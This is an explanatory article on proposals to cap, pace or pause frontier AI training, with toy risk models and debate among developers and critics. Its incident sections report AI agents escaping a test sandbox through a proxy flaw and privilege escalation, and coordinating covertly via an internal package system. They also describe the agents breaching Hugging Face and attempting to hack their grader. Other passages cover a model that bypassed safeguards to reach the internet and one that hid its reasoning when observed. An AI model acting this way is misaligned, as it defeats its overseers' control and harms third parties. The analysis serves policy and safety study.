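# Partial and temporary limits on frontier AI training as a way to reduce risk

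## How frontier models are trained, and why limits are being discussed

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A few companies build such models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, with Chinese developers some months behind. During 2026 several of these companies, and more than a thousand of their employees, supported having some way to slow their work. Most proposals from them and others fall well short of a halt. They include caps on the computing power used to train a model, waiting periods between models, capability thresholds that a developer may cross only with certain safeguards in place, and pauses of a few weeks. These limits would gain time but would not solve the problems that worry their supporters, and as of early December 2026 people disagree about whether gaining time counts as progress.

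### How developers make a model

A large language model is a file of numbers called weights, or parameters. The largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. The weights determine how the model turns an input into an output. They start out random, and training adjusts them until the output becomes useful. Anyone who downloads or steals a copy of the file needs only enough chips to run the model.

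In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The usual measure of performance is perplexity, and lower is better. A model that gives the right token a probability of one in eight, on a geometric average, has a perplexity of eight. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming stage of training, which is one reason it appears so often in proposals for limits.

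After pretraining, a model can continue a text but needs further training to do tasks such as repairing a broken program. Developers do much of this training with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (often another program) scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use this method to make good agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The known weakness is that a grader can score only what it measures, so training also reinforces tricks that earn a high score without doing the task as intended.

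Running a model is called inference. The weights stay fixed while the model produces output for customers or the developer's own researchers.

These stages have different hardware needs. Pretraining a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips with very fast links between them, because the chips have to combine their results after every small step. Reinforcement learning also needs a cluster for the weight updates, but much of its work is inference (the model producing attempts for the grader), which a company can spread across less tightly connected machines. A single copy of a finished model runs on one server or a small group of them. A company needs large numbers of chips for inference only when it serves millions of users or runs thousands of agents at once, and those chips can be in different places.

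Engineers measure the effort in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into a model. For pretraining a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per weight to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the weight. In designs that use only some of the weights for each token, N counts only those. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 20,000 chips would finish the training in about 87 days.

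Raw compute understates progress because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since a reference date. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every year, a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have an effective compute of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP two years later. A fixed cap on raw FLOP would then allow four times as much effective compute as when it was set.

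### The unresolved risks

Developers cannot yet make sure that a model's goals match what they intended. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that this mismatch, called misalignment, may not show up until a system has more autonomy or capability, and people could lose control of a misaligned system capable enough to resist correction. Monitoring should help, but according to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Misuse is a separate danger, since even a perfectly obedient model could help someone attack computer networks or build a biological weapon. The evidence on cyberattacks is already concrete. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, reports that agents in her group's tests can discover and exploit flaws in real software. Recursive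 self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement, would make both dangers worse, because each generation of models might arrive before people had finished checking the last. It is uncertain how near this is. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models already wrote most of the code added to its codebase. But writing code is not the same as directing research, and Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* described humans as still firmly in control of the process that summer.

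### How limits reached the agenda

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but no leading company adopted the pause. Two months later some of the most influential people in the industry signed a one-sentence statement, quoted in Campanella (2024), that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority but committed them to no specific action. That same month OpenAI's leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever explained in *Governance of superintelligence* why they would not go further. They wrote that stopping the creation of superintelligence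 (AI far beyond human ability) would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and would take something like a global surveillance regime. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time.

The event that did most to change the mood happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and ran them in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, but they escaped. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how they exploited a previously unknown flaw in a proxy server, then raised their own access rights until they reached a machine with an internet connection. Citing OpenAI's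 technical report, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) adds that the agents had turned an internal package-management system into a message board, where they shared technical information and coordinated without human direction. They targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by combining some of its publicly exposed credentials with weaknesses in its infrastructure. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production dataset workers, gained full administrative control of at least one production node and downloaded four private code repositories.

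OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July. It told Hugging Face the next day and the public on the 21st. Nolan reports that by then Hugging Face had found and contained the intrusion on its own and gone to law enforcement.

OpenAI initially explained that the models had been extremely focused on solving the benchmark they were taking, ExploitGym, and had inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that the agents also tried to hack into the grader. Either way, the incident looks much like a larger-scale case of the weakness of reinforcement learning, in which a model seeks a high score by a route nobody intended. Its significance is harder to judge. Nobody was hurt, the economic damage was minimal, and OpenAI stressed that its normal production environment works differently from the test. Amodei replies that an equally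 misaligned but more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. This is one executive's forecast about a competitor's failure, though he concedes that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. Whether or not the forecast is right, the case is relevant to the debate on limits because the model that did most of the work was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule that governed only public releases would not have covered it.

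On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on the techniques and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One copy of the page lists 1,171 signatories; Infobae's *Empleados de OpenAI, Anthropic y Google piden poder frenar la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported 1,293 a couple of days later. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and several senior people at Google. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within hours.

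The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not for anyone to slow down now, on the ground that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. That claim is plausible. Amodei has since estimated that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a company that stopped alone for half a year could expect to fall behind. The signatories share that premise, but their personal comments show that they otherwise differ a good deal. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that no single actor is willing to leave. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. So many signatures from rival firms are good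 evidence that the worry is widespread inside them, but weaker evidence that the signatories agree on any particular limit.

On 12 September Amodei published his essay urging the industry to slow capability gains while continuing to train models. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as replying, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* connects the pause to another incident, in which an internal model bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 30 November both companies issued statements within hours of each other. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and proposed principles for legislation, while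 OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the three men who in 2023 had called it risky to stop superintelligence, now wrote that they would rather never build it than build it in a way that gave up human control. Critics can point out that Anthropic had listed its shares on the Nasdaq only eleven days before the statements.

### The range of positions

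Some people want no limit on training at all. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, disagrees with Amodei and Altman's view that the industry needs to slow down, according to the Chinese edition of UA.News' article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The article also points out that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for Nvidia. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules written in its favour.

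President Trump is sceptical of slowing down too, but his administration has intervened in model releases. In June 2026 he signed an order for a voluntary framework under which federal agencies could see certain models up to 30 days before release, and that summer officials held up or restricted releases by both Anthropic and OpenAI. These measures apply to finished models, and the administration has not backed a limit on training. The Chinese government has not proposed a cap or a pause either. It regulates the AI services offered to its public, and it has agreed to a hotline with Washington for reporting AI incidents.

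Anthropic and OpenAI support pacing, and Musk has spoken in favour of it. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define it as influencing when developers in one or more countries build AIs that exceed a chosen level of capability. Others use the word more loosely. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, likes the idea of adjusting the speed of development to what institutions can absorb, but complained in mid-November that "no one knows what that means" in practice. As a result, Leicht argued, opponents attack measures that supporters do not want, and supporters claim benefits that might never come.

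Supporters of a temporary pause want frontier training to stop for a set period and then resume, as the signatories of the 2023 letter did. Leicht thinks this would be a blunder because work would resume later from a worse position. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", chiefly because authoritarian states might get there first and because he believes careful developers can build AI safely. The difference between pausing and pacing is small in practice, though. Amodei describes a delay in pretraining, but StanislavKrym (2026) calls it a pause in the title of a post about the same essay, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

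Supporters of a long halt would stop the development of superintelligence until there is good reason to think it safe, however many years that takes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, wants an international treaty to do this, because its researchers expect a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. The Future of Life Institute has moved in the same direction since its letter calling for a six-month pause. In October 2025 it gathered signatures for a prohibition that would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could proceed safely and the public strongly supported it. Some supporters of a long halt would let the development of narrower AI tools continue in the meantime, so their proposal would limit only part of the field.

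## What counts as progress while the danger remains

None of the limits now under discussion would make a superintelligence safe. Supporters who describe such a limit as progress may mean that it lowers the total probability of a catastrophe, gains time, or leaves people better able to take the next step. A limit can do any one of these without the other two.

The total probability of catastrophe covers every cause over the whole period of danger, so a limit that only delayed risk by a year would not lower it. If each developer, acting alone, left detailed virology protocols out of its training data, would-be attackers would get less help from models and the total would fall a little. But models would still reach every other dangerous capability on the same date, and governments would be no better prepared to slow AI development.

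A limit may gain time and nothing else. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who expects the present course to end in human extinction, gives an example in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before it uses a new model for research on improving later ones. Häggström calculates that if six more generations of models remain before the company can no longer stop its AI, the promise gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. He would be glad of the extra weeks of life, but he still expects extinction.

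A cap on training compute at ten times the largest run so far would do neither of these things for a while, because nobody would reach it. But if developers had to report their runs to show that they were under the cap, officials would gain data, trained staff and a rule they could tighten later. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) defends early safety commitments on similar grounds. AI companies have made "if-then" commitments, which name a capability and the safeguards a model must have once it has that capability. Many are vague and thinly justified. Karnofsky compares them to a minimum viable product, a rough first version that a company tests and improves. He suggests that critics worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revise their commitments and whether they ever settle the questions they list as open. It is fair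 to judge a loose cap the same way, and if nobody has revised it after several years, it probably was not a first step.

### The argument for buying time

Amodei made the best-known case for delay in September 2026. He writes that studying alignment in the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can act, deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them. Amodei believes that if developers had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and used it to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

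Four things have to be true for this to work:

1. The limit delays the date at which AI becomes dangerously capable.
2. Safety work continues during the delay.
3. That work lowers the risk.
4. The delay does not add as much risk somewhere else.

One company's delay moves the date only if that company would have got there first or if its rivals also wait. Because the leading developers are a few months apart, Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pretraining run may not change the date for the world. Amodei's year or two would require coordination, first among companies in democracies and then between governments. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Even if Amodei is right about the value of an extra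 year, it may be impossible to get one.

There is some evidence that safety work continues during a delay. Amodei wants to use the time for better day-to-day operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic used its six weeks to move staff to security and monitoring, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count is the company's own, and it doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many the staff would have fixed anyway. Fixing such issues makes it harder for a misaligned model to break out, but it does not give the model better goals.

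People disagree most about whether the work lowers the risk enough to matter. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Zvi Mowshowitz, of the blog thezvi, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems. But he says Amodei's essay doesn't explain why they would do the same for superintelligence, or how Anthropic would find out in time if they didn't. Even inside the leading companies, nobody seems to think the work is finished. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as saying that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

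### A toy model

A simple model helps show how much depends on the speed of safety work. Its numbers are invented and are not estimates of the real risk.

Suppose that safeguards against a dangerous capability are either ready or not, and that while they are not ready they have a constant chance per unit of time of becoming so. Call the rate r and set it at 0.2 a year, which means an average wait of five years. If the dangerous capability arrives after T years, the chance that the safeguards are still unready is exp(−rT). A delay of D years changes this to

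exp(−r(T + D)) = exp(−rT) × exp(−rD)

so the delay multiplies the chance of being unready by exp(−rD), whatever T is. The table gives the resulting cut for several rates.

| Rate r (per year) | Six weeks | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 18% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 39% | 63% |
| 1 | 11% | 63% | 86% |

These are shares of the chance before the delay, not percentage points. If the capability would have arrived in three years without a delay and r is 0.2, the chance of being unready is 55%. A six-week delay lowers it to 54%, a one-year delay to 45%, and a two-year delay to 37%.

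Amodei gives no rate, but his claim implies a minimum. If "greatly" means at least halving the risk, a two-year delay is enough only if r is at least about 0.35, so that the average wait for safeguards is about three years or less. A one-year delay is enough only if r is at least about 0.7, so that the average wait is less than a year and a half. Anyone who agrees with him therefore has to think that adequate safeguards are fairly close. For someone who thinks present methods will never produce them, the rate is zero, and a delay helps only if people use it to find different methods.

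But a year's delay can help less when the rate is high than when it is moderate. If the capability is three years off and r is 1, the safeguards will probably be ready anyway, so the delay lowers the chance of being unready by only 3 percentage points, from 5% to 2%. The reduction is 10 points when r is 0.2 and 4 points when r is 0.05.

Faster AI development raises the chance of being unready when a capability arrives. The Straits Times also reports a finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If the whole field doubled its speed while safety work stayed at the same pace, a capability due in three years would arrive in eighteen months. At a rate of 0.2, the chance of being unready would rise from 55% to 74%, and a year's delay would lower it only to 61%. On these assumptions, pacing would recover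 some of the time lost to the acceleration, which is close to how Amodei describes its purpose.

The least realistic assumption is that the rate is constant. Six weeks could be worth more than 2% if a company moves many of its engineers to safety work, which raises the rate, or less if the company carries on as usual.

### What waiting does to different risks

The model leaves out whatever else might go wrong during the delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks is useful here. State risks come from being in a certain condition and grow with the time spent in it, while step risks come from a transition. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* attributes the distinction to his book *Superintelligence* and adds that the philosopher Toby Ord prefers "transition risk" to "step risk". Nuclear war is a state risk, since every further year with nuclear weapons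 brings another chance of it. The danger that the first superintelligence turns out to be misaligned is a step risk.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares delaying superintelligence to postponing heart surgery. A patient with severe heart disease has a small chance of dying on any given day, and the chances add up. Surgery carries a much larger risk all at once, but a patient who survives it can expect many more years. Postponing the operation adds days of disease and makes the operation safer only if a better surgeon or method becomes available. Similarly, delaying superintelligence always adds state risk (the danger that builds up during the wait), and it lowers step risk (the one-time danger of the transition) only if someone uses the time to prepare.

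Bostrom summarises a model by Binder in which the best time to go ahead is when the proportional yearly gain in safety has fallen to the level of the background hazard. Suppose going ahead now carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, and this risk falls at the toy model's rate of 0.2 a year. The best wait is then about eight years if the background hazard is 1% a year, and about one year if it is 5%.

According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI, which add up the longer we stay in it, to be low compared with the step risk of the transition to AI. That favours patience, but a partial limit in 2026 would hold the world in a different state, in which companies already run models that can attack computer networks and thieves could steal the weights. The yearly risk of standing still is therefore probably higher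 than when he wrote the book, though nobody has measured it well.

### Why a partial fix can fail to help

Putting one part of a solution in place without the others can make matters worse. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed this for economies in 1956, in their theory of the second best. If an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for its best outcome, meeting the others is in general no longer the best thing to do. For example, a monopolist whose factory pollutes a river keeps output low to keep prices high, and so pollutes less than competing firms would. Breaking up the monopoly without a rule on pollution lowers prices but increases pollution.

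AI development has several problems at once, including hasty training, weak security and rivals who differ in how careful they are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careful developer has an 80% chance of reaching superintelligence first, with a 10% risk of catastrophe if it does. A careless rival has the other 20%, with a 30% risk. The total risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. Now suppose a limit binds only the careful developer. It uses the time to cut its own risk to 8%, but its chance of being first drops to 50%. The total risk is now 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 30% = 19%. To keep the total at 14%, the careful developer would need about a 73% chance of being first.

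These numbers illustrate the old arms-race objection. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes the writer Scott Alexander's worry that safety advocates would mostly slow down the United States and leave the lead to others. The answer is a limit that binds both developers. If each cut its risk by a fifth and their chances of being first stayed the same, the total risk would fall from 14% to 11.2%. For the same reason, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want any intervention to avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious laboratories and countries.

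Safety research can have a similar side effect. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out that selfish actors who value their own survival may be willing to take large gambles, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. A developer that would not launch at a 20% risk might launch at 10%, exposing the world to a risk it would otherwise have avoided for the time being.

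Lipsey and Lancaster's result removes the presumption that partial limits help, but it does not show that they usually fail. A supporter therefore has to show whom the limits would bind, whom they would not, and what the unbound parties would do.

### Whether safety research needs the next model

If researchers could learn little from the models of 2023, perhaps they cannot learn what they need about the models of 2028 until those exist. A limit on capability would then also hold back safety work, and the rate in the toy model would fall during the delay. Better models may also be better safety researchers. Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. Given a similar budget of five to seven days, the models improved performance by 97%, and two human researchers improved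 it by 23%. The comparison covered only one problem and two people, but if the result holds more widely, each new generation of models would speed up safety work on the next.

Amodei replies that current models are already an almost endless source of insight. Researchers could keep studying them during a delay. A limit can also exempt safety work. Anthropic's waiting period stops a new model from working on capabilities but lets it work on safety. The objection is stronger against a delay that comes years before the danger, when researchers would be studying systems unlike the dangerous ones. Bostrom accepts this point. For many settings of his model, the best strategy is to move quickly to highly capable AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Developers would have to recognise the right moment and stop then, after a race that had given them strong reasons to continue.

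### Slowing down without stopping

Häggström objects that pacing does not go nearly far enough. He asks the reader to imagine driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon, in thick fog and with no idea where the edge is. He likens Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to about 50 km/h, when the only sensible thing is to stop the car. After Amodei put numbers on his plans in November, Häggström decided that 50 had been too generous and that the new speed was more like 85.

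The image helps show what the disagreement is about. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 50 km/h needs less than a third of the distance it needs at 90, while a car at 85 needs about nine-tenths. The lower speed helps a lot if the driver can see some way ahead and is willing to brake, but it only delays the fall if the driver can see nothing. The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to both sides on whether developers would see the edge. It was a warning that came before anyone was hurt, but OpenAI took days to notice it.

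Häggström thinks 84 days is not much, and the toy model supports him. At a rate of 0.2, a delay of that length cuts the chance of being unready by about 4.5%. He also thinks that six generations may be a gross overestimate of how many remain, and his calculation assumes that no overhang builds up during each wait. His main objection is to the alternative Amodei compares the offer with. He agrees that three extra months are better than none, but says Anthropic could also give up the project. He holds that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid it, without waiting for competitors to do the same. Amodei would presumably accept this principle but deny that it applies, since he believes that AI can be built safely and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Stopping unilaterally also has a second-best problem, because it could hand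 the lead to someone less careful. This matters less to Häggström, who expects the careful developer to fail too.

### What delay costs

The analogy of a car in fog leaves out the reason for the journey, which supporters of AI think matters a great deal. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later. Bostrom starts from the 170,000 people who die every day. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live, or about 1,400 if superintelligence lowers their risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, doing so still raises life expectancy in this model when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

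This compares launching now with never launching, which few supporters of a partial limit want. When Bostrom allows for safety progress, short delays are often best. A low initial risk favours launching as soon as possible, and a higher one favours waiting, though usually for less than ten years. The best wait is shorter when safety progress is either very fast or very slow, for much the same reason as in the toy model.

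About 170,000 people die each day, so delaying superintelligence by a year would lose at most about 62 million lives, on the generous assumption that it would prevent every death from the day it arrived. In a world of eight billion people, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If the risk starts at 25% and falls at a continuous rate of 0.2 a year, a year's delay lowers it by 4.5 points, which is easily enough. If the risk starts at 4%, the same delay lowers it by 0.7 points, which is not quite enough.

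All these figures count only people alive now. Bostrom makes that choice openly and notes his earlier result that, if future generations also count, even very long delays can be worth it when they lower the risk of extinction. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic predicts that people will quote the calculation in favour of acceleration even though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. A reply defends counting only people alive now as a possible part of a more plausible view, not as the correct view. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing and finds that position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

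A partial limit should also sacrifice less than these sums suggest, because people would keep the models they already have. Fist and Khan argue that a temporary limit on automated AI research need not slow innovation overall, since companies could move staff and chips to applying AI in other fields. That seems right for tools that work today, but patients whose cure depends on a model that nobody has trained yet could still have to wait longer for it.

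### Acting on uncertain evidence

Fist and Khan are less sure than Amodei that the danger justifies any slowdown. They take the worry about automated AI research seriously and cite a simple METR forecast that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But they think shortages of computing power or diminishing returns could keep progress at its current speed, and as of August 2026 an independent index from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration. They call the severe risks plausible but hard to evaluate on existing evidence. They also fear that frightened politicians would adopt crude measures, such as the proposed ban on AI data centres.

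Some of the evidence has since become stronger. In *Crunch time is now more than ever*, Häggström (2026) discusses METR's November report on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. He quotes the AI risk analyst Ajeya Cotra, who calls the report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra adds that it points to much shorter timelines only if read naively. The report covers the speed of research at one company, and people who accept it can still disagree about how dangerous the resulting models would be.

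Uncertainty about the danger weakens the case for delay but doesn't eliminate it. If there is only a one-in-five chance that the toy model's danger is real, a year's delay is worth a fifth as much, while the forgone benefits stay the same or grow, since safe AI would deliver them more reliably. Fist, Khan and colleagues therefore lean towards measures that would be worth having even if the danger turned out to be small. They want public reporting on automated AI research, better technology for verifying agreements and more capacity in government to respond. These measures would gain time only once somebody used them to slow something down. They also want to extend the American lead over China, to give the United States more time to manage the risks. A reader commenting on their first essay asks how that fits with moving resources away from the frontier, since a longer lead would presumably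 mean more of the capability research that they may later want to slow.

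## What a partial limit restricts

A limit gains time only if it stops developers from doing something they would otherwise have done. The limits companies and researchers have proposed apply to five things: the computing power in one training run, the capability a model may reach, the use of new models in AI research, the manufacture of chips that can train models, and the start or continuation of a particular run. This list excludes rules that only make a company hold back a finished model. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count such delays as pacing, because they do not slow the growth of capabilities.

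### Compute per training run

A cap on training compute forbids any run above a set number of FLOP. Developers can usually tell in advance whether a planned run would be legal, because the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D needs only two numbers. A model with 10¹² active weights (the ones it uses for each token) and 2 × 10¹³ tokens of training text takes

6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That would break a cap of 10²⁶, but the developer could comply by cutting either the weights or the tokens by a sixth.

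The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a treaty centred on a compute cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring; smaller runs would not. The example run is 120 times the cap, and even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the permitted amount. With approval, a company could still train a model with 8 billion active weights on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and too high a threshold could be disastrous. The coalition would introduce the scheme in stages, and the parties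 could change the thresholds later. The treaty is meant as a halt that might last decades, but a milder agreement could use the same rule with a higher cap.

The draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore get around the approval rule quite easily but would struggle to break the ban.

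Any cap needs a rule about what counts as one run. If developers could start each run from the previous run's weights, ten legal runs of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model trained on a total of 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set their thresholds in total training FLOP, which closes this loophole as long as inspectors know a model's training history.

People could keep using existing models. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines a regime based on the same draft, allows this on the grounds that today's systems are not catastrophically dangerous. If someone built a system that was, governments would also have to monitor inference, for example by checking that chips ran only approved models.

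Better algorithms let developers get more from each permitted FLOP, so Scher and colleagues would restrict research on them too. Developers can also use more compute after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can show frontier-level capability if it reasons at length in writing, makes many attempts, or works inside software that gives it tools. For example, if a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem on each independent attempt, twenty attempts give it a 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% chance of at least one success, with no further training. Repeated attempts help only if the model can sometimes solve the problem and something, such as a set of tests, can identify a successful attempt.

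### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would limit what a model can do, regardless of what it took to train. OpenAI wants developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to pass each one only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Below the current threshold, developers could train as many models as they liked. The proposal does not yet contain a number or name anyone to judge the safeguards. In a post reprinted by NDTV Profit (2026), Altman called it "a high-level idea" and said the details will matter a lot.

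At the first threshold, developers would have to show monitorability, meaning that people can tell what a model is doing and why. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that about half the time, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, could tell it was being tested. The model also wrote much less in its chain of thought (its written reasoning) when told that someone was reading it. These findings help explain the requirement.

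OpenAI's preferred yardstick for capability is perplexity, which it would use alongside other evaluations. For each token in a test text, the model's loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The perplexity comes from the average loss over the whole text:

perplexity = exp(average loss)

A fall in the average loss from 1.8 to 1.7 therefore takes the perplexity from 6.05 to 5.47.

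Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for this measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better pretraining, which perplexity tracks. He also published OpenAI's figures for the average loss, which it calls log-perplexity. The table converts them to perplexity, assuming natural logarithms, and lists the abilities he associates with each level.

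| Model | Average loss | Perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at the level in the last row but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to settle how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first uses them. He also wants a common limit that no developer crosses until people have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's chain of thought. He worries that AI could produce many improvements in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, as it recently did with solutions to open problems in mathematics, and that safety work would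 not keep up.

A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a cap on compute because it accounts for better algorithms as well as bigger training runs, both of which lower the loss. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a much better basis than compute alone for this reason. Developers can also monitor the loss during training and stop when it reaches the limit.

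But perplexity depends on the test text. Code is usually easier to predict than a novel, and OpenAI's figures come from its own internal codebase, so they cannot be compared with another company's scores on other text. Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses are 0.8 and 1.0, and their perplexities are 2.23 and 2.72. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, but a model trained on more code would still tend to predict code better, even if it is no more capable at other things.

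These problems may also affect OpenAI's own series. Zvi mentions a concern that the figures do not correct for a change in how the models split text after GPT-4, and says that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts this but thinks it possible, because OpenAI has little test text that it kept out of training.

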